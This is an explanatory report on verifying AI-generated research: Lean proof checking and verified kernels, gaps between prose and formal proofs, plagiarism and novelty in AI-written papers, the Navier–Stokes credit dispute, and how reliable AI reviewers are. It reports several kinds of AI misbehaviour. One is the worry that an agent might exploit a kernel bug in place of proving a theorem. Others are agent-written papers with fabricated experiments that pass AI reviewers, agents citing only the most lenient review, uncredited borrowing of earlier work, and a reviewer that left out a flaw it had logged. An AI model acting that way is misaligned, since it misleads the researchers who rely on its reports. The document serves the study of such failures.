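Lean code can also tamper with Lean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For these, it recommends always using a program called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves the same statement using only permitted axioms.

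| Check | What it can catch | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the code | Broken proofs | That no placeholder or added axiom is hidden elsewhere |
| Listing the axioms | Placeholders and added axioms | That the code does not bypass the kernel |
| Rechecking the stored proofs | Theorems added without the kernel's approval | That the code does not change what the statement means |
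| Comparator | A changed statement, or an attack on the computer | The challenge file, the sandbox and the kernel |
| Several kernels | A bug in one kernel | The challenge file, and that the kernels do not share a bug |

Even the two strongest checks depend on the challenge file, so it matters who wrote it. In OpenAI's repository, the challenge file for paper 194 states Corollary 5.4. Comparator could correctly pass a proof of that corollary, but the paper's main theorem would still be unchecked.

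### Kernel bugs and verified kernels

Buzzard asks his last question because the kernel is also a program and can have bugs. The serious kind, called a soundness bug, could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few soundness bugs for many years. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and in 2026 there was a short burst of discoveries in Lean's kernel, other programs that check Lean proofs, and other proof assistants. The Lean team published reports on such bugs on 1 and 24 August.

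People also worried that an agent told to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug in the kernel instead, if that was easier. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. For an ordinary paper, then, it is much more likely that the formal statement doesn't match the paper than that the kernel accepted a false proof.

The best defence against such bugs is to check the same proof with kernels that different people wrote in different ways. In October, Lean's creator announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that `lake check` now rechecks a project in a sandbox. Adding `--paranoid` runs four more kernels, called nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

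Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, ordinary set theory contains objects that behave as they describe. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction.

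The official kernel checked this consistency proof, but a false theorem would get through only if the kernel had wrongly accepted the proof and con-leche also had a bug affecting that theorem. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run, is more plausible. To guard against this, con-ron reimplements con-leche in another language, Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method. Because the two share that method, their errors aren't fully independent, but they are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

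Con-leche was new when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people used it immediately. Mickus and Petkevičius report that the people checking the proof confirmed its statement with comparator and con-leche, then ran the full proof through nanoda and a stand-alone version of the official kernel. These checks address all four questions for a proof that nobody could have read in full.

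Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. If nobody has yet run a second kernel on a huge proof, that may reflect the limits of the available tools more than the quality of the proof.

### A Lean proof need not follow the written one

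A paper with Lean code contains two proofs, one in prose and one in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks only the second. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the two can differ, both in small examples and in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

Their simplest example is the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the Lean proof compiled. The compiled code therefore did not confirm the written proof.

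An agent usually translates a prose proof by writing Lean code with the prose as a guide, then compiling and revising the code until the kernel accepts it. No step in this process tests whether the Lean proof still follows the prose, so the two can differ. If the prose contains an error, the agent can get its Lean proof accepted only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues found two differences between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which undoes a derivative in one fixed direction for functions on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the result using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5.

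Someone who knows Fourier series, which split a function into waves of different frequencies, can check the paper's version by hand. If the function has *m* + 4 derivatives, the size of its wave at frequency *k* falls off like |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Undoing the derivative multiplies that size by up to |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies it by another |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows like *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = *r*⁻², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, given the paper's earlier bound on how much undoing the derivative can enlarge each wave. The Lean proof used a wasteful estimate and got |*k*|⁻⁴.

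The second, larger difference is in a later step that helps show that two solutions must be the same. In this step, the paper bounds a term involving pressure. The Lean proof uses a different argument, which avoids a theorem the paper cites, and reaches a different bound. This bound contains an extra quantity, so a reader can't recover the paper's bound from it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. This is consistent with their findings, because Lean's kernel checked only the formal argument, from the axioms to the final statement, and not the prose. If the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the theorem is true even if every paragraph of the written proof contains an error.

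Bastounis and colleagues also write that a Lean translation may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. They are right that it doesn't guarantee the argument is correct, but they are too pessimistic about most cases. An agent can follow a sound strategy more easily than it can replace a hopeless one, so a Lean proof with much the same structure as the written proof is some evidence that the written proof is correct. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person can still compare one lemma with its Lean version. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two differences in under four minutes, and Bastounis and colleagues then confirmed them by hand.

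Whether a difference matters depends on what the reader wants from the paper. Someone who cites only the main theorem can ignore the prose. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 needs to know that the Lean code supports only the weaker version. Someone who wants to learn the method has to check the written proof as if there were no Lean code.

Formalisation can also check the written proof, if people record where it differs from the formal one. Lu and colleagues wrote 25 notes on places where the Lean proof and the published one disagreed, and human supervisors decided which to correct. The comparison revealed that the published theorem lacked two conditions and that several error bounds were wrong, even though human experts had written the proof. Readers should ask for a list like this, because it shows that someone compared the two arguments.

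### Reading a proof that has no Lean code

If a proof has no Lean code, somebody has to read it. Even a low error rate is a problem in a long proof. If each of 200 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). Few readers can check 200 steps with equal care, so they should concentrate on the steps where errors are most likely or would do the most damage.

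If an agent-written proof relies on other papers from the same system, readers should check those papers first. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after its release, and Retraction Watch reports that a single sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None had Lean code. A reader who had checked only the two later papers might have found every step in them valid.

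**Signs.** A wrong sign can ruin a proof without making the text look odd. If an argument needs two equal terms to cancel, a sign error turns *a* − *a* = 0 into *a* + *a* = 2*a*, and every step that relies on the cancellation fails. Readers should look for places where terms cancel or an inequality changes direction, and try a number there. In the polynomial example, trying *x* = 0 exposes the error, because *p*(0) = 1 but the wrong factorisation gives (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1.

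**Results from other papers.** A proof may use a theorem where its conditions don't hold, or misstate its conclusion. The reader has to open the source, list the conditions and find where the proof establishes each one, then compare the conclusion with the one the proof uses. In one of the errors that Lu and colleagues found, the published proof replaced one measurement with another and left the error bound unchanged, although the cited result adds an error term. Experts who know a result well may be the most likely to miss such an error, because they don't look the result up.

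Phrases such as "a direct calculation shows" or "the other case is similar" usually mean that the author did the work and left it out because it was dull. In an agent-written paper, nobody may have done the work, so readers should carry out at least the steps that the main theorem depends on. If a "direct" calculation takes two pages and a new idea, the omitted step may be the hard part of the problem.

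**Late sections.** The pieces of a long proof often have to fit together in its last part. A constant chosen in section 2 may have to satisfy a condition that first appears in section 9, and the small error terms from each stage have to add up to something small enough. Several of the mistakes in the proof that Lu and colleagues formalised involved conditions like these. Readers who start on page one may run out of time before they reach this part, so it makes sense to read the statement of the theorem and then go straight to the section that assembles the proof, which also shows which lemmas matter. The section "What referees, acceptance and AI reviewers add" describes what mathematicians found when they audited ten of OpenAI's proofs.

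A good first step is to test the theorem on the simplest cases, such as dimension one or the number zero. This takes a few minutes and sometimes shows that the theorem is false.

A reader can also ask an agent to formalise the most doubtful lemma, then ask Buzzard's questions about the result. This takes much less work than formalising the whole paper. If the agent succeeds, the reader can trust that lemma. If it fails, the lemma may be wrong, or Mathlib may lack the necessary definitions. For example, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

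A theorem can be true even if an error makes its proof fail. Here, the polynomial is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, despite the wrong factorisation. The reader should send the author the exact line containing the error, treat the theorem as unproved until someone repairs the proof, and check whether any other result they rely on uses the theorem.

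## Checking whether the result is new and whose it is

A proof can pass every check in the previous section and still be decades old, because none of those checks compares the paper with earlier work. The risk is greater with language models because they have learned from much of the published literature and can describe a known idea in new words without citing its source. Readers who build on such a paper miss the earlier work and any faults people have found in it, and they may credit the wrong people when they cite it.

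### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often this happens by asking 13 experts in language processing to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote 36 new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 documents were showcased examples from earlier projects: four proposals from a study by Si and colleagues and ten papers by the original AI Scientist.

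The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the people who wrote the supposed sources whether they agreed.

Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Six more cases went unconfirmed because their source authors could not be reached, and including them raises the share to 36%. The experts rated only two documents completely original. The showcased documents did no better than the rest, with plagiarism confirmed in 5 of the 14, compared with 7 of the 36 new proposals.

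One of the showcased AI proposals described a way to tell when a language model is unsure of its answer. Its method matched a 2023 paper step by step, except that it replaced the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected, with a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had missed the match, but they were scoring novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source. On average, they rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones.

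The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Telling the experts to presume plagiarism may also have made them too quick to find it, since the source authors lowered 6 of the 18 scores they ruled on to below 4. The experts did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that models borrow more than people do.

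Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measuring how many copies each detector caught. They tried the last two detectors on only 36 copies.

| Method | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| A language model given both the copy and its source | 89% |
| A language model that searches a database of papers | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
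| A language model relying on memory | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 33% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenScholar, an AI system for searching the literature | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | 0% |

A model can recognise a copy fairly easily when it has the source, but finding the source is hard. Every document in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original paper as a copy.

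### Newer models and the Erdős problems

Evidence about newer models comes from the Erdős problems, more than 1,100 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed on a public website. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them, and another AI system wrote the proofs in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of the problems it proved already had published solutions. Problem 397 had appeared on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

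There have been other cases like this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public register of AI work on these problems. The register lists about 60 solutions that AI produced with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, somebody later found such work. So roughly three in ten of the solutions that first looked new had a precedent, and that share could rise as people keep searching. Separately, a Google system went through 700 of the problems and addressed 13. Five of its solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature.

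These rates aren't comparable with Gupta and Pruthi's 24%, because a model can solve an already solved problem without copying anyone. But they show that "open" on a list of problems often means only that the editors don't know of a solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report using the model to find published solutions to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open problems, had to drop a group theory problem for the same reason.

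Other AI solutions do seem to be new. In *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Scientific American reports that a 23-year-old with no advanced training solved an Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, after leading mathematicians had tried and failed.

### A search procedure

Anyone who wants to build on the epidemic paper's method, or credit somebody for it, should search for earlier work. A health department deciding whether to close schools does not need to know whether the paper is original.

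1. **Restate the idea.** Write it in two or three plain sentences, without any terms the paper invented. The "resonance graph" proposal becomes "ask a model the same question several times, record how similar each pair of answers is, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is unsure".
2. **Search by mechanism.** Try the plain description, then the words that other fields might use. The epidemic paper claims that no earlier simulation included school buses, but older work may call them "pupil transport" or treat them as a kind of commuting. A language model can suggest synonyms.
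3. **Search by result.** Somebody may have reached the same conclusion in another way or in passing. Scientific American describes a remark in a 1981 paper that solved Erdős problem 1089 without its author realising it. Some solutions never mention Erdős, so a search for the problem's name would miss them. For a theorem, search for special cases and equivalent forms too, and include theses and competition problems.
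4. **Follow citations from the nearest work.** Check both the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. The reference list of the paper being checked is a poor starting point, because models that Gupta and Pruthi asked for citations usually gave a few famous papers.
5. **Compare the closest candidates part by part.** A language model can do the first pass, since this is the step where models did well. A person should then read the passages it matches.
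6. **Ask a specialist.** "Who has done something like this before?" is a better question than "Is this new?", because it prompts the specialist to look for a source. The author of the nearest earlier work will know the area well, but also has an interest in being cited.

### Why an agent's own novelty check is weak evidence

Many research systems claim to check whether their ideas are new. The system Gupta and Pruthi used collects up to 100 papers, narrows them to the ten most similar and asks the model whether any is substantially the same as the proposal. It discards only about 1% of proposals.

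Suppose 1,000 proposals go in and 990 pass. If 24% of those 990 are borrowed, 238 borrowed proposals have passed. At best, all ten discarded proposals were also borrowed, in which case the check passed every original proposal and 238 of the 248 borrowed ones, or 96%. A pass would then multiply the odds that a proposal is original by 1/0.96, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence of originality.

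When an agent checks whether its idea is new, it takes its search terms from the proposal, so it can miss earlier work that describes the same idea under another name. The same model also proposes the idea and judges it, and may miss the same precedent both times. The check is more useful if the paper lists the searches, the closest papers found and how the new work differs from each, because a reader can then test those claims.

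### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search can't show who had an idea first if the earlier work was unpublished. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced related results 12 hours earlier. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had proved with a great deal of help from AI that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force.

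They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that the method constructs a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow amplify. Earlier versions needed a rougher force.

In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had their Euler result on 15 August and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He says he knew of almost nobody else working with smooth forces, so hearing that OpenAI's proof was "forced" was "a bright red flag". He says that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions and got no answer, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author. But Buckmaster says he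 does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force, so the agents could have found a proof that uses a force without a tip. It also says its agents' Euler proof used no force, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced version. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he was discussing who might rewrite OpenAI's proof and never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He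 apologised for asking why Buckmaster would risk his career.

OpenAI's statements about training data changed within days. It first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a later statement that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough, but the statement does not cover earlier drafts or mention Alpöge's prompts.

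In November the pair published new proofs without an outside force, which Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proofs were made with heavy use of AI and come with Lean versions. The Euler paper is readable, but the Navier–Stokes paper is not yet professionally written.

| Equations that break down | With a smooth outside force | Without one |
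|---|---|---|
| Euler | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | OpenAI reported a proof in September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu published one in November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

The November papers show who published what, but not how OpenAI's agents found their proof in September. Outsiders can't see the pair's prompts or OpenAI's training data. OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, so influence through training was possible, but the dates don't show that it happened. Removing names from data would not remove the mathematical ideas in it.

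Comparing the two sides' proofs would be of limited help. Bubeck says they differ significantly. Even if specialists found a shared idea, both sides could have taken it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, since OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. TNW suggests more useful evidence: which Codex plans the pair used, whether those plans allowed training on their data, and the agents' logs. The logs could show what the agents read while working, but not which training texts shaped the model.

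The rumour may have mattered even if no data leaked, because hearing that somebody has solved a problem is a reason to spend heavily on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that rumours about Anthropic prompted the attempt. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas.

Until better evidence appears, a reader can credit each group for what it published, credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the method behind the forced Euler proof, and describe the origin of OpenAI's proof as disputed. The dispute does not affect whether the theorem is true.

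### A new theorem or a new method

A theorem can be new even if the method used to prove it is not. For example, Erdős problem 728 was open until an AI solved it with known methods. Papers often don't distinguish between a new theorem and a new method, and readers who accept the theorem may also accept an exaggerated account of the method.

This happened with a result about the permanent of a matrix, one of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The permanent is like the determinant but with only plus signs. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it is *ad* + *bc* instead of *ad* − *bc*. OpenAI's paper proves lower bounds on the work that any method of a certain kind must do to compute the permanent. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines three assessments of this work. All three were favourable about the proofs,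 and none identified a confirmed substantive error. Their main criticisms were of how the paper described its originality and assigned credit.

The proofs use two established tools. One, Baur–Strassen differentiation, turns a procedure for computing a polynomial into one that also computes all its partial derivatives with little extra work. The other is a way of counting coefficients. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that only the constructions that make these tools effective for the permanent are new. These constructions are a real contribution, but not a new general method.

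A reader can tell the two apart by listing the techniques in a proof, looking up which ones already have names, and seeing what remains. Later use by other people is stronger evidence. For example, another of the ten results constructs a group with an unusual property, and other mathematicians have since used that proof's mechanism to build new examples. Someone who needs only the bound for the permanent can cite OpenAI's paper alone, but any description of the technique should also cite Baur and Strassen.

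## What referees, acceptance and AI reviewers add

Referees, specialists or AI reviewers may already have made some of these checks. A reader who knows what they checked can skip part of the work, but can seldom learn this from an acceptance or a good score.

### What an acceptance is worth

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* summarises two early acceptances, both from 2025. Sakana AI entered three papers by its system The AI Scientist v2 for blind review at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology then reported that the language-processing conference ACL had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. Main conferences usually have a higher bar for acceptance than workshops, but people helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript, review it internally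 and answer the referees.

An acceptance means little unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰).

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the organisers accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. For 23% of the submissions, but only 15% of the accepted papers, authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. That 15% is about 7 papers, and a proportionate share would have been 11, so the gap could be due to chance.

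Acceptance by an ordinary conference is also a noisy signal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same sample of about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of all decisions, which implies that each accepted about a quarter of the papers. At those rates, out of 1,000 papers, both committees would accept 125, each would accept another 125 alone, and both would reject 625. The second committee would therefore accept 50% of the papers that the first accepted and 17% (125/750) of those that the first rejected.

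So acceptance carries some information, but the committees could agree and still be wrong. NeurIPS tells its referees to examine a paper's core arguments rather than verify every line.

### Ten polished pages at SODA 2027

Kretschmer, who served on the programme committee of the algorithms conference SODA 2027, reports that it received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, 12 were weak and AI-heavy. Six of those were bad enough to reject without consulting outside experts, but the other six were harder to spot. One received good scores from experts who had read the first few polished pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

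Those experts may have followed the rules. SODA guarantees only that its committee will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, and the committee decides whether to read the rest. Kretschmer calls this standard for conferences in theoretical computer science, where the proofs often come after page ten. A reader should find out how much of the paper the referees were required to read, and start checking from there.

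The 42 papers are one reviewer's sample, and nobody else has checked Kretschmer's judgments. Even if the papers were a random draw, the share of such papers in the whole conference could be from about 17% to 44%. After a 50% rise, a third of all submissions are extra, which is close to 12 in 42. That fits Kretschmer's guess that AI caused the rise, but the match could be a coincidence.

### Referees who had worked on the same question

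In a shadow evaluation, like the one mentioned earlier, researchers referee an agent's answer to the central question of their own unpublished paper. They have spent months on the question, and the agent can't find their answer online. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method in August 2026, using two papers intended for NeurIPS. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from those a model can handle.

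Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who refereed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who refereed the other, found the experiments bizarre and the prose so hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

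The checks in earlier sections might have found little wrong with these papers. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had also written code to reproduce every result. The papers failed because the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within hours, and didn't go back when the remaining idea proved weak. Someone who knew the research question could see these problems, but the logs don't show which better experiments the agents should have run.

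Two papers are a very small sample, and the referees had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an agent had written the papers, had their own approach to defend, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of its lead authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the failures, but newer models may do better.

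A reader can show an important paper to someone who has worked on the same question and ask what they would have tried that the agent did not.

### The audit of ten proofs

Specialists have examined the ten mathematical results that OpenAI released in August 2026 in more depth than most conference referees could. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 written assessments, at least one for each of the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result remains. To help readers interpret this finding, the table lists the four outcomes the audit uses, with reasonable advice for acting on them in the last column.

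| Outcome | Meaning | What a user of the result should do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid step, an unmet condition or a counterexample | Stop relying on the affected claim until someone repairs it |
| Unresolved gap | The paper doesn't justify a necessary step well enough for others to verify it | Treat the claim as unproved |
| Expository omission | A derivation is missing, but a reader can supply it without changing the claim | Fill it in, then use the result |
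| Verification incomplete | The reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge either way | Treat that part as unread |

The third outcome applies to a calculation in Chapter 10 that is described as "direct" but given without its steps. The last outcome describes only the review, but it is easy to mistake for approval of the proof. Chapter 8 is the main example. Neither of its two assessments confirms an error, but one recommends major revision because several analytic passages are too compressed to verify. Someone told only that "no errors were found" would not know this. OpenAI also released Lean proofs of the main results, so the theorem in Chapter 8 may hold even though nobody has fully checked the written argument, provided that the formal statement matches the written one.

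Chapter 6 shows that reviewers make mistakes too. Its proof uses the condition

average of *P*(*W̄*ᵢ | *W*_D) > *δ*

where the bar over *W*ᵢ means "not", so the condition is about the chance of failure. An early audit objected that the condition pointed the wrong way. It did, in the text the reviewer had, because a program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar and turned failure into success. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Anyone who finds a fatal sign error should look at the original page before writing to the author, especially if a language model found it in extracted text.

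The auditors are not independent. They disclose that they organised the project, contributed assessments of their own, including the one for Chapter 6, and used AI to help write and check the article. The 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers, and three chapters have only one assessment. The audit is good evidence that people looked seriously at all ten results and found no lasting error, but it doesn't establish that anyone has reconstructed all ten proofs.

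### Later use of a result

Other mathematicians' work can also support a result, and how much it does so depends on how they used it.

The strongest support comes from a different proof of something that implies the result. Chapter 7 is about finding the point of a regular grid that lies closest to a given point. OpenAI proved that it is hard even to get within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest distance, where *n* is the dimension. A later paper by Song raises the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so OpenAI's conclusion follows if Song's proof is right and the two papers define the problem in the same way. A reader should still check whether the new proof uses a step from the old one, because then one mistake could invalidate both.

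Sometimes the later work supports only part of the claim. Chapter 4 refutes a conjecture by constructing infinitely many examples of a certain kind. Zhou independently found two such examples, which refutes the conjecture but doesn't confirm that there are infinitely many.

As mentioned earlier, two later papers reuse the mechanism of the proof in Chapter 3. Anyone adapting the construction has to understand it, and so has a good chance of noticing a serious flaw, although neither paper checks the original line by line. A paper that only cites the theorem and builds on it adds almost no evidence that the theorem is correct, since any error would carry over. An encyclopedia entry adds almost none either. MathWorld, an online reference work, now lists several of the ten results, which shows only that people have noticed them.

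### AI reviewers' scores

AI reviewers are language models asked to referee a paper. Kim and colleagues note that one AI conference, AAAI-26, used them on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Authors also use them, and may report that an AI reviewer recommended acceptance.

Such a recommendation depends heavily on the model. At Agents4Science, three models scored all 253 papers from 1 to 6 with the same instructions. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.2. One paper was "technically flawless" in Gemini's review, while the human expert suspected that its authors had shown only their positive results. On the 79 papers that human experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' scores by 2.7 points on average, and the other two models' by about 1. The organisers had picked those 79 for their high AI scores, which probably exaggerates the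 gaps. Newer models' verdicts also differ. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that one judge passed twice as many papers as another on the benchmark of 15 open problems described earlier.

Fabricated papers can score well with AI reviewers. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an agent write papers reporting experiments nobody had run. Three OpenAI models refereed them, with a pass mark set to let through about 32% of real ICLR submissions, the conference's own acceptance rate. Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on how the agent had written them.

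The AI reviewers often flagged a problem and passed the paper anyway. Of the three models, the one that raised integrity concerns most often still gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to look for fabrication in a follow-up test, the share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector flagged 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of real ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of fabrication by only about 1.8.

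Those models are now old, but the gap between comments and scores remains. Nguyen and Bagci tested three Claude 5.5 models on 60 recent papers. When they changed five numbers in a paper to wrong values, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, yet the average score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered scores by less than 10 points. Readers should therefore ignore an AI reviewer's score and read its comments.

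They should also ask for all the reviews. The agents in the shadow evaluation sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, and most of the reviews were negative. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports, which an author could also do on purpose.

### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Researchers measure how useful the comments are by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve systems. The table compares a single model, GPT-5.5, given only a simple request for a referee report, with the system that did best on each type of error.

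| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Best system, astrophysics | Best system, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 78% | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as an abstract that contradicts the results | 67% | 69% | 82% | 84% |
| Misreported citations | 22% | 29% | 47% | 60% |

The choice of model and the instructions mattered most. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, went from 29% to 61% when it received detailed instructions on what to check. Even then, it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. The system with the best result on astrophysics citations is designed so that it must retrieve the sources. Zubeldia and colleagues built that system, so its overall lead deserves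 some caution, but anyone who asks a model to check citations should still attach the cited papers.

False alarms were rare except in mathematics. In papers with no planted errors, 30% of the complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% were false in machine learning. If a model flags an equation as wrong, that is only a reason to check the equation.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that every measure taken had been reported. Language models seem to be much better at noticing mistakes in the text than missing information, so they may overlook selective reporting. The best system made about 51 comments per paper to catch about 7 planted errors, and Litvak didn't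 check how many of the other comments were right.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026) built a reviewer that read each paper four times, and at least one of the four reviews caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. When they tried it on papers withdrawn from arXiv by their authors because of an error, it identified the stated flaw in 16%, or 26% if a similar complaint counted. The drop has several causes, since most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, some of the withdrawal notes were vague, and the system ran on a model from 2025. Subtle flaws in reasoning are hard to find even when planted. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned such a flaw in 27% of 115 papers, and sometimes it had recorded the flaw in its working log but left it out of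 the review.

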